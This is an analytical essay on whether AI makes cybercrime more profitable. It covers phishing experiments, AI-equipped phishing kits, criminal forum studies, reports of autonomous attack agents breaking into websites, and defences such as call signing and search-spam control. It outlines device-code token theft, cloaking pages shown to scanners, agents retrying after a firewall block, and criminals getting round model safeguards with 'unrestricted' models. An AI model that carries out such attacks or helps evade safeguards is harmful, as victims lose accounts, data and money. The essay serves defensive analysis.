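Even three cents is too much to spend on old-fashioned spam. Storm's pharmacy took in about 26 cents per visitor, and the spammers probably kept half of that, so they would have lost money paying 49 cents for an extra visitor. AI tailoring therefore opens up a middle range of attacks, between bulk advertising and carefully researched fraud, in which a click is worth at least a dollar or so.

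The click rate also doesn't measure how much an attacker would earn. In this experiment, a click led to a page about phishing, so nobody knows how many people would have gone on to enter a password. Curiosity about an academic conference might lead many people to click but few to enter a password.

AI did better in another experiment with tailored emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), emails tailored entirely by AI got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary scam emails got 12%. But the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so if the groups were about equal, each rate could be off by 20 percentage points. The researchers also calculated, using an economic model rather than data on criminals' earnings, that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

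Stronger models would probably narrow the gap that Czybik and colleagues found between AI and the human writer. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the study's local models, and downloadable models have improved a great deal since. The university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise a week before it began, which probably lowered every click rate in the study.

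### Did the emails have to pass a filter?

The university whitelisted the sending server in its spam filter, so the click rates apply to people who received the message, not to everyone an attacker tried to reach. If a filter had blocked 90% of both the generic and the tailored emails, the cost of an extra click would have risen from $0.49 to about $4.90.

Czybik and colleagues report separately that the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attack. This result counts against filters that judge a message by its language, since a fraudulent conference invitation can read just like a genuine one. It is weaker evidence about large providers, which can compare mail across many organisations and act on complaints. The researchers noted that a filter could have reliably recognised the campaign by the sender names they reused.

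AI can also help defenders detect phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate email as phishing. This is encouraging, but 381 emails are far too few to show that the false-positive rate is low enough for an email provider. Even if all of them had been legitimate, the true rate could still be up to about 0.8%, whereas SpamAssassin's default setting wrongly flags 0.06% of legitimate emails.

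### Services with AI built in

Most criminals can rent or buy something similar to the Czybik system instead of building it themselves. *InboxPrime AI phishing kit*, from the email security company Abnormal AI, describes one such product, which the company first saw in October 2025. The customer picks options from menus, and the kit writes the emails, varies the wording and checks whether they look like spam. The sellers switched from a subscription to a single payment of $1,000 for the source code. Abnormal AI counted about 1,300 members in the kit's community by November 2025, though not all of them necessarily bought the kit.

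The built-in spam check gives customers some of the feedback that earlier spammers could get by testing messages on a private copy of SpamAssassin. Customers benefit from the testing without having to know why a message failed, so they don't learn much from it.

EvilTokens, which appeared in early 2026, exploits a Microsoft sign-in method designed for devices without a convenient keyboard. Normally, the device shows a short code, which the user types into Microsoft's website on a phone or computer. In the attack, the criminal's server requests a code and a phishing page displays it to the victim. The victim enters it on the genuine Microsoft site, not a fake login page, and completes the usual security checks. Microsoft then sends the criminal's server an access token, which gives it access to the victim's account.

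These codes expire after 15 minutes, so most recipients would read an emailed code too late. According to Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover*, Microsoft's researchers found attackers getting around this limit by automatically generating the code once the victim reaches the page, so the 15 minutes start only then. This improves the attack, but it needs ordinary programming rather than AI.

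Devendorf (2026) explains in *EvilTokens*, written for Abnormal AI, that the service uses AI mainly after the theft. A version of Meta's Llama model reads the stolen mailbox and extracts account numbers, payment deadlines and the names of people who handle money. Another model translates emails for criminals who don't know the victim's language. Devendorf states that the service does not use AI to write the phishing emails.

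Other investigators disagree, perhaps because they saw different customers. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* found no two identical lures across 344 victim organisations in one wave of attacks and credits AI with personalising them. Huntress sells protection against such attacks, and emails can differ without anyone having tailored them. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes two lures, sent four minutes apart, that were nearly identical except for short random strings, a trick spammers were using in 2003. The two emails were still well targeted, because they impersonated a real supplier and asked about unpaid invoices.

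The attackers hardly needed the latest AI. Cisco Talos, citing research by the security company Sekoia, reports that they used Llama models and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to produce three possible frauds for each stolen mailbox. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), criminals generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced systems but are making gains anyway.

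EvilTokens costs $1,500 plus $500 a month, or $7,500 for the first year. The average business email compromise (BEC) complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000, so one success of that size would cover the fee many times over. The AI reader should also let one criminal search far more mailboxes, since Devendorf estimates that it saves hours on each. It makes each response less work to follow up, which, by Herley's argument about Nigerian scams, could raise profits even if the phishing emails got no better.

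Huntress measured a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The starting point must have been low, because Microsoft wrote that the technique was not yet at the scale of other trends in the first quarter. According to Cisco Talos, Microsoft also reported much higher success rates than in earlier device-code attacks, but Talos gives no figure. The gain may not last, because companies can block these attacks entirely by switching off device-code sign-in, which Devendorf advises them to do unless they need it.

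A newer service, Athena StealthRoute, focuses on preparing and hiding attacks. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) reports Abnormal AI's finding that the service's "AI Studio" performs six tasks. Five produce lures and related material. The sixth writes harmless web pages, which the service shows to security scanners while it sends real visitors to the phishing site. Customers must get the tools that steal passwords or tokens from other sources.

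Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages linked to Athena StealthRoute at around 2,280 of its customers in the six months to 9 October 2026, or about 15,000 a month. It also pointed out that the service's links and shared servers remain recognisable when the wording changes, so defenders can use them to identify the messages and ignore the wording, which AI makes easy to vary.

### Has yield gone up?

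Microsoft detected fewer phishing emails in June 2026 than in January. It counted 2.9 billion in January and 2.6 billion in March, and *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports 2.7 billion in April and 2.4 billion in June. If AI had made mass phishing much more profitable, one would expect criminals to have sent more of it.

Part of the fall could not be real, because the count leaves out phishing emails that nobody recognises. Microsoft's data on BEC give little support to another possible explanation, that criminals are sending fewer but better emails. Generic openers rose from 82–84% of first messages in the first quarter to 87–92% in the second, while requests about invoices almost disappeared. A generic first line can still lead to a skilful conversation, but the counts don't cover anything after that line.

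The number of BEC attempts spiked in April but did not climb steadily. It reached nearly 9 million that month, then fell to 3.4 million in May and was 3.9 million in June, about where it had been for the previous year. Microsoft attributes the spike to a few very large campaigns.

On 1 June, a criminal used a simple script to reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some emails asked for lists of customers who owed money, and others posed as the chief executive and asked the payroll department to change a bank account. The script wrote to addresses such as "payroll" and "hr" and filled in an executive's name, without the sender researching anyone. Every message passed authentication because the sender had set it up properly for a Slovak domain and used Amazon's bulk email service.

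Each email also contained a web bug, which Microsoft thinks the sender used to decide which recipients to pursue. It would work just as well for comparing two versions of a message, so this mass attacker had a usable feedback signal. The attacker could have done everything Microsoft describes without a language model.

The biggest changes in these figures have other causes. In March 2026 Microsoft and its partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that gets around one-time login codes. Its volume fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, although more than half of that drop had happened by January. No other service replaced it at a similar scale. At its height, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 1% of the phishing emails Microsoft detected, so its decline can't explain the fall in the total.

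Some attackers moved to another channel. By the end of June, fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though that was still only about 10,000 attempts a week. The callers usually posed as technical support, and a growing share of the calls went unanswered or ended quickly.

Losses would be a better measure than message counts, but the FBI's full-year figures end in 2025. They show no rise in the average loss from business email compromise and leave out failed attempts, so they can't show whether AI raised the yield. The evidence for a higher yield is therefore limited to click rates from experiments and Microsoft's unquantified report about device codes. The evidence that messages became more fluent and varied is much stronger.

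## Are low-skilled attackers getting better, or only their tools?

Because AI may have written a criminal's emails, researchers who want to know whether unskilled criminals are improving have to study the criminals themselves. They need to compare what those criminals could do before they had AI with what they can do now. Some evidence of this is in criminals' forum discussions and in the records they leave when they use AI.

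### What criminals tell each other

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, is the most thorough study of the forums. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. If any post in a thread contained one of the terms, they kept the whole thread.

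The search found 808,526 threads, but most predated ChatGPT's release. Removing those left 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. A later sample, which runs to 10 July 2026, has 175,290 threads.

Nobody could read that many closely, so the researchers picked 3,203 threads from the first sample. They took 300 at random across forums and dates, another 300 spread across topics that a program had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had marked as being about AI coding. Two researchers read and categorised all of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

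The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed than the others, but on their own they would have been misleading, because AI coding was only a small part of what forum members did with AI. The researchers also used the model to look for threads in which AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier. It marked 106, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so that number can't be used as a count of criminals whom AI has helped.

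In practice, members mostly used AI for schemes that few people would call hacking. They used it to fill websites with articles and collect advertising money, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and chat with the targets of romance scams. Each page or account earned very little, and a scheme that worked often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

From 2024 the website owners complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting their sites. Many responded by using AI to produce more pages. Spammers had similarly sent more messages when filters reduced the value of each one, but in the website owners' case AI had also partly caused the fall in income. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots too, and began having fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices.

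Beginners who wanted to hack got little from AI. Most low-skilled attacks use scripts that somebody else wrote, which are cheap or free and already work. A beginner with a chatbot has to describe the program, test it and recognise what is wrong with it, and forum members said repeatedly that this requires some understanding of code. When one member posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware from antivirus software, another mocked it as easy work for a threat analyst.

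"Dark AI" products, which sellers advertised as models made for crime, were no more useful. Many members asked for free access, but hardly any described a success. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, also relied on commercial ones.

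Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with AI built into it. They thought this was significant because a working method would normally have led to a trade in guides and services.

In January 2026 forum members began to adopt Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. The researchers read another 575 threads from the later sample and found that Claude mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members often announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. A tool that makes everybody faster doesn't give any one seller much of an advantage. Prices for software work were falling, and some people were supplementing their income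 from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

The two terms in the study's title describe the smallest and largest changes the researchers thought plausible. In "vibercrime", the smaller change, criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their business changes little. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster but spend part of the time they save checking the model's code. More beginners join and sell poor products built on code they don't understand.

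In the "stand-alone complex" scenario, one person could buy or assemble a system of AI agents that does the work of several specialists, from breaking in to dealing with customers. This would remove many of the barriers to entry in the six-stage account of how cybercrimes grow. Attackers would still compete for victims and for machines to hijack, and faster automation could make that competition worse.

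Neither scenario requires anyone to become a better hacker. Up to July 2026, the forums looked much more like vibercrime, although Hughes and colleagues saw modest signs of the other scenario among people who ran many bots and websites.

Those people are also the best evidence in the study that practice matters. They had spent years learning to make automated accounts look human to the platforms that tried to ban them, and they found some of the most effective uses for AI. They could also see when a platform had banned an account, which is feedback most email spammers lacked. But they were already experienced when they started using AI, and many still made very little money.

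### What the forums can't show

Researchers can study these forums because anyone can join them, so the data leave out invitation-only groups. The study also did not set out to cover organised crime or state hackers. Forum members who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The argument that success would create a market is reasonable for tools that people can sell, but weaker for a method that earns its owner more if kept private.

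The study tracks topics over time, not individual members, so it can't show whether the people who complained in 2024 were doing better by 2026. A smaller study of 160 forum threads by Benoît Dupont and colleagues also found a good deal of scepticism. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont expects fraudsters to adopt AI sooner than malware writers, partly because individuals have less AI protection than organisations. Dupont calls this assessment very uncertain.

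The data also end in July 2026, before some of the most striking reports of attacks by AI agents. By mid-October, the security company Bitsight had described a surge in forum discussions about autonomous agents.

### The cases AI companies report

The best-known early case is from August 2025, when Anthropic reported that AI models were carrying out cyberattacks as well as giving advice about them. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes how criminals used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, government and the emergency services. Anthropic attributed the campaign to one actor and concluded more generally that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime.

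Seventeen victims are a lot for one operation, but we can't tell from that number how skilled the criminal was at the start. An experienced extortionist who had saved some time would produce the same count as a beginner who had gained a new ability. The count also leaves out anyone who tried something similar and failed.

Anthropic published its next large collection in September 2026, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.) CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

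That would be an important change, but lone criminals and undergraduates can be highly skilled, especially undergraduates who study computer security. If AI lets a talented student do what only a government team could do before, far more people become dangerous, but the typical forum beginner may not be one of them.

Broader evidence comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to organise AI to carry out a whole operation, rather than in technical skill. This fits the argument in the forum study that organisation matters more than programming in most cybercrime. But organising is also a skill, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

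Other companies' cases don't all involve much AI or much skill, as OpenAI's 2025 report and Microsoft's account of the payroll fraud showed.

### What attackers' own logs show

Biasini's study of attackers' prompt logs comes closest to showing what the attackers could do before AI helped them. Talos, the Cisco security research group where Biasini works, judged several attackers' abilities from the questions they asked and the mistakes they failed to notice.

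| Operation | Operator's own ability | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding targets with traffic from hijacked televisions | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool that the operator struggled to change |
| Checking which addresses on old mailing lists still worked | Good at bulk mail, weak at programming | A large but unreliable mailing system |
| Stealing passwords and access keys from websites | Moderate at running attacks, weaker at programming | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
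| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Moderate at running servers, weaker at programming | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
| Testing Brazilian websites, perhaps partly with permission | Junior to intermediate in security, less able as a programmer | About 1.9 million password guesses and no login |

The first operator is the closest to a complete beginner. This person seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions already, gave the model very short instructions, and got a working tool. But AI gave this person a new ability without the understanding needed to improve it, so every fault meant going back to the model, which became less and less likely to help.

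The mining operation doesn't show much about AI, because the recovered conversations don't connect the model to the mining software. The operator got in by trying blank, default and weak passwords. Once some machines were mining, the operator mostly worked on reconnecting those that dropped out and did little to improve how they broke in, so they were mainly practising maintenance.

The mailing operation offers a rare look at the same bulk mailer many years apart. Talos linked it to the operator of a website that had harvested its users' address books between 2009 and 2011. By 2026 this person understood sender reputation and knew how much mail each provider would accept. The system rotated five subject lines and recorded how often recipients opened each one, a kind of test that could let a spammer learn from sending mail in volume.

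But the system worked badly. The dashboard once reported that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived, which the operator didn't believe. Google's figures showed that none of the mail was passing the DKIM signature check, a fault that lasted for the whole period covered by the logs. Gmail eventually began to limit the mail. The AI had built most of the system and spent much of its time repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. The operator had long experience with bulk mail but didn't know enough to supervise the AI's programming.

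Talos concluded that existing skill largely determines what an attacker can achieve with AI. The most capable attackers it studied built systems that impressed the researchers, including some that found previously unknown software flaws. AI may therefore have widened the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers, even where it helped both.

Talos and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues disagree about safeguards, the training and checks that make models refuse harmful requests. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, while the forum study found that they frustrated users and made it harder to work at scale. Both may be right about the people they studied, since someone who gets a model to cooperate leaves a long log for Talos to find, while someone who doesn't is more likely to complain on a forum.

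### When the model improves and the attacker doesn't

Criminals can get better results each year without learning anything, because the models improve. Suppose a beginner succeeds in 2% of attempted break-ins with last year's model. Comparing that rate with the same person's rate after a year's practice on the same model would show the effect of practice. Comparing it with the rate of a similar beginner using this year's model would show the effect of the new model.

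| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 12% |
| The same person after a year's practice | 3% | 14% |

When the success rate rises from 2% to 14%, the new model alone accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points, and practice alone accounts for one. The last point arises because practice helps more with a better model. If the person had to go back to the old model, the rate would drop to 3%, so an observer who took the sevenfold rise as a measure of the person's skill would overestimate how much they had improved.

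Nobody has figures like these for real criminals, but better tools tend to help many people at once, while practice mostly helps those with long experience. The mass adoption of Claude in early 2026 looks more like the effect of a better tool. Members who could already program got more from it, but their advantage came from knowing how to program rather than from having made many bad attacks.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the company that made it can't ban them from using it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares these models with the best closed ones. If that gap stays the same, a criminal who downloads a model in December can do roughly what the best closed models allowed in May or June.

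A criminal who sent no attacks during those months could download the same model on the same day as one who spent them sending bad attacks. The practical delay may be longer than six or seven months, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and someone has to set them up, but criminals can rent the hardware and copy the setup.

### An agent that does the practising

With a chatbot, the user still has to run the code, notice when it fails and report the error. An agent does this work itself. As Hughes and colleagues explain, an agent combines a model that can request actions, such as reading or writing a file, with software that carries them out and returns the results. The software repeats this until the task is finished or the agent stops without finishing it.

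Suppose a beginner downloads an attack script and it stops with an error about a missing component. In the past, the beginner would have had to look up the error or ask on a forum, and would either have learned something or lost interest. An AI agent can read the error, install the component, rerun the script and deal with any further errors, so the beginner gets a working script without finding out what was wrong with it.

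This can be far more efficient than sending many attempts and hoping that one works. If a program might have any of 1,000 faults and each error message rules out half of those that remain, ten attempts are enough to find the fault. Checking the faults one by one would take 500 attempts on average. But the method works only when errors are informative. A wrong password rules out only that password, which is why an AI model could help the operator in Brazil make 1.9 million guesses without success.

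Spammers rarely got such informative errors, but a failing program usually produces one immediately, and a website responds to almost every request. An agent attacking a website therefore gets much of the feedback that spammers lacked.

There is now fairly good evidence of criminals using agents in this way. In the Brazilian case the model issued more than 500 commands, and when a firewall blocked one of its tools, it changed the tool's requests and tried again. Talos also describes a Spanish-speaking attacker whose agent worked through a list of apps by itself and copied a database with records of over 1,300 users.

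ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case, in which attackers' agents took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details, all in less than six hours. The campaign obtained thousands of credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* says that when Google reported on such systems in September, it had seen agents troubleshoot their own failures but had seen no attack run from start to finish without human direction.

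*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports on a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents began attacking online shops and company websites on 25 September. The hacker's instructions totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. About three weeks later, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, or roughly 8%. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. The campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per successful break-in.

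Each site cost the hacker about $4 to try, so they hardly needed to choose targets carefully. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected to the company and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. They reported getting in after hours of trial and error. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, said this was "not script kiddie stuff". A script kiddie is someone who runs other people's code without understanding it.

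In this case, the agents, rather than the hacker, failed repeatedly before succeeding. The hacker's own ability is unknown. The instructions included preferred tactics, so this person knew something about intrusion. But the hacker and others who ran advanced attacks had neglected basic security. Fagerland found them by searching for copies of Cairn, the free agent platform they were using, that they had accidentally left visible on the internet.

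The harm this hacker did is also uncertain. Reuters, which published Satter's report, couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. But another Cairn user whom Fagerland watched stole a large number of credit card details. In a separate series of attacks in September, agents helped criminals breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records.

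In November Google reported what it believed was the first attack in which AI handled every stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that when a software maker released a fix, AI agents compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and used it against systems that might not have been updated. The targets included French media and education websites. Fagerland had described a very similar degree of autonomy four weeks earlier, so whether Google's case was the first depends on how much human involvement one allows.

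Google thought more attackers would adopt such systems because the barrier to entry was low. But many AI-assisted attempts are still poor. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work. An agent that can test its exploit may be able to repair it, whereas a person who posts the model's first answer just adds another untested exploit.

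Other reports from the autumn describe one operator with 12 agents and targets in 11 countries (Acronis' *BOSSAI*) and a system of 44 agents used against Japan (The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026)). *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study that also found criminals' agents acting autonomously. The number of agents is a poor measure of an attacker's skill, because starting the 44th takes little more effort than starting the second.

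When a session ends, an agent loses what it learned unless somebody saves it. Some operators keep files of instructions and results for the next session, and Talos expects private attack toolkits to improve as agents analyse the logs of earlier attacks. If that happens, running many attacks would lead to better ones after all, but the improvement would be in the toolkit rather than the attacker's skill, and anyone who obtained a copy would have it.

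Failed attempts can also help defenders. When criminals use a company's service, the company can examine what they tried. Anthropic says it used the operations it disrupted to strengthen its safeguards.

### Trials with beginners

Case reports leave out most of the people who fail, but a controlled trial can include them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

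This is good evidence that access to a chatbot doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The result also doesn't transfer directly to hacking, where an AI agent can perform the task and detect errors itself. In a laboratory, a person has to handle the materials, may wait days to find out that something has gone wrong, and may not be able to describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

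Even skilled people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed up their work but took 19% longer with them. Forum members' enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps them, as are some of their complaints. The experiment may not show how much AI helps criminals now. Its tools are well out of date, and its developers were working on real software projects, where careless code causes trouble later, while many criminals need code to work only once.

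Newer models may change the result for beginners either by explaining things better, so that more users learn, or by doing so much of the work that users no longer need to learn. The autumn campaigns point towards the second, at least for attacks on websites. A trial could distinguish the two by giving beginners an agent for several weeks on a practice network and then testing them again without it. If their scores fell back to where they started, the improvement would have come only from the agent.

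## Which conditions favoured attackers and which favoured defenders?

Email providers block most spam, but that could be because their filters are good or because email is easy to filter. Defenders elsewhere have had mixed results against cheap mass abuse. Phone companies fight automated scam calls, search engines fight pages written to manipulate their rankings, the streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of AI-generated songs a day, and software makers must handle large numbers of newly found flaws.

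### Robocalls and scam texts

A robocall is an automated call that usually plays a recorded message. Internet calling made robocalls very cheap, and for years callers could display any number they liked, which is called spoofing. Phone companies can't filter by content, because nobody has said anything yet when the phone rings, so they have to judge the caller instead.

American phone companies began signing calls about five years ago under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, explains the system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company that puts a call on the network records the caller's number, its own name and a grade for how well it knows the caller. It signs this record with a digital key, and the company receiving the call checks the signature. An A means the signing company vouches for the customer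 and for the customer's right to use the number. A B covers only the customer, and a C covers neither.

As with email authentication, the signature shows who vouched for the call, but a dishonest company can vouch for anyone. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of calls with each grade and the percentage of calls at each grade that were robocalls. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 calls.

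| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade | Robocalls per 10,000 calls | Other calls per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 | 3,326 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 | 548 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 | 738 |

A call graded C is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But a company that blocked every C call would also block about 12 other calls for each robocall it stopped, and it would miss the roughly two in five graded robocalls that have an A.

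Some of those A grades are clearly undeserved. The ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls. TNS (2026), which like TransNexus sells call-protection services, found an A on 17% of calls it had confirmed as spoofed. One company told the FCC that firms that originate calls are paid for the volume of traffic, not its integrity, which gives them little reason to be strict.

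Many calls also arrive with no signature. TransNexus put the share of signed calls at 54.8% in August 2026, the highest it had recorded. According to TNS, the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the calls they pass to other companies, while the rest sign around 20%. Signatures travel only over internet-based networks, and older switching equipment strips them out. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some providers were deliberately sending calls through old equipment to hide that they had signed them. If so, those providers adapted, but the scam callers need not have learned anything.

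A small number of carriers may be a chokepoint for illegal calls. The FCC cites a ZipDX analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined and 45 accounted for 90%. The FCC's database lists 10,872 providers. This is one firm's sample, but the concentration resembles that of the three banks that handled payments for most spam-advertised goods.

Visa could fine a bank, and the bank then closed the account. Phone companies, by contrast, kept carrying scam calls from a company called SK Teleco after investigators had repeatedly traced calls back to it, according to a consumer group quoted by the FCC. Phone companies already had a duty to know which other companies they took calls from, but the rule let them choose how to meet it.

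In May 2026 the FCC proposed much more specific checks on each provider's owners, finances and record. Providers would also have to disclose earlier business names, since an expelled company can come back under a new one. In November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). New Hampshire and other states also want scammers cut off from legitimate numbers (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2026). It's too early to know whether any of these measures work.

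The number of robocalls has changed little so far. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that there were 50 to 55 billion a year for the past five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). However, July itself was the busiest month in a year. About half of that month's calls were telemarketing or suspected scams, and the rest included calls people may want, such as payment reminders.

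Complaints about unwanted calls, by contrast, fell from 5.0 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book for Fiscal Year 2025*. Complaints may have fallen because phones now label or silence more of the calls, or because people have stopped bothering to complain. In a statement published by the FCC (2026), Commissioner Trusty described the results of call signing as uneven, which seems fair.

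The signatures don't cover text messages, though carriers can check the wording and links of ordinary texts much as an email provider would. The New Hampshire office puts scam calls and texts together at about 29.6 billion in 2025, with losses of nearly $2 billion, or almost 7 cents per attempt. Storm's pharmacy took in less than a thousandth of a cent per message, but the comparison is imperfect because that figure is revenue from selling pills, not losses to fraud.

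Phone companies also have to be more careful than email providers to avoid blocking legitimate messages. Ferrara notes that Cisco advertises an email filter with fewer than one false positive in a million, and a person can still find a misjudged email in the junk folder, whereas a blocked call might be from a hospital. FCC rules forbid phone companies to block a call to the emergency number 911 unless they are certain it is unlawful. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) proposes to rate phone companies partly on how often they block legitimate calls, while acknowledging that a customer's own phone company doesn't control every stage of a call.

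### Search-engine spam

Google has the overview that phone companies lack, since it runs the whole ranking itself. It has still struggled with spam.

Much of this spam exists to earn commissions. For example, a website recommends a pair of headphones, a reader follows the link and buys them, and the shop pays the website a share of the sale. The website needs a high position in the search results, and writing a page that ranks well is cheaper than testing headphones.

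In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", for about a year, until September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo roughly every two weeks for most of that time. Pages with commission links made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, but only 2.35% of a large collection of web pages.

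Most of that gap comes from the type of search, because someone who searches for the best anvil wants reviews, and reviews often have commission links. The researchers also ran the searches on ChatNoir, a simple search engine for research that spammers have no reason to target. It returned such pages 18% of the time. That is a fairer baseline, although ChatNoir searched a smaller and older collection.

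Google changed its ranking substantially eleven times during the study. Spam sites often disappeared after a change, either at once or within two weeks, and then pages with many commission links slowly climbed back. Bevendorff and colleagues thought search engines and spammers were most likely taking turns in the lead, rather than one side steadily winning. Google's results improved a little. Bing's most link-heavy results had almost 70% fewer commission links in August 2023 than in February, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had cracked down or Google's changes had put some of the sites out of business.

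Search spammers get excellent feedback because anyone can search and see where a page ranks, whereas an email spammer rarely knows which folder a message reached. The search engine gets poor labels. A reader who buys mediocre headphones may never find out that the reviewer hadn't touched them, and even the two researchers who sorted the websites agreed only about 76% of the time. The search engine also has to rank something first, even if every page on the topic is bad.

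Reputation is less reliable here too. Some spam sites seem to have been respectable until their owners sold them or lost them to hijackers. Others began with plausible reviews and suddenly switched to mass-produced lists. In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, Google's Elizabeth Tucker (2024) announced rules against buying expired sites and renting out a trusted site's reputation. Google later said its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%. This is the company's own measure, and the published study ended before the changes.

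Amazon could be a chokepoint, since its commission programme was by far the largest in the study. But Amazon gains a sale each time a spam page works, so it has less reason to act than a bank facing a fine. Chatbots may be a bigger threat to search spammers, as they have already drawn visitors away from many of the website owners on criminal forums.

### Songs that few people play

Deezer (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

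Fraudsters usually upload songs and have automated accounts play them to collect royalties. If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fake, genuine listening to those tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years.

Deezer labels the tracks it identifies as AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience. But most new songs by human musicians also get very few plays, so a fair test would compare AI tracks with human ones uploaded on the same day. AI tracks that the detector misses are also counted as human. The low share of streams going to AI tracks therefore can't show how much Deezer's defences reduce their audience.

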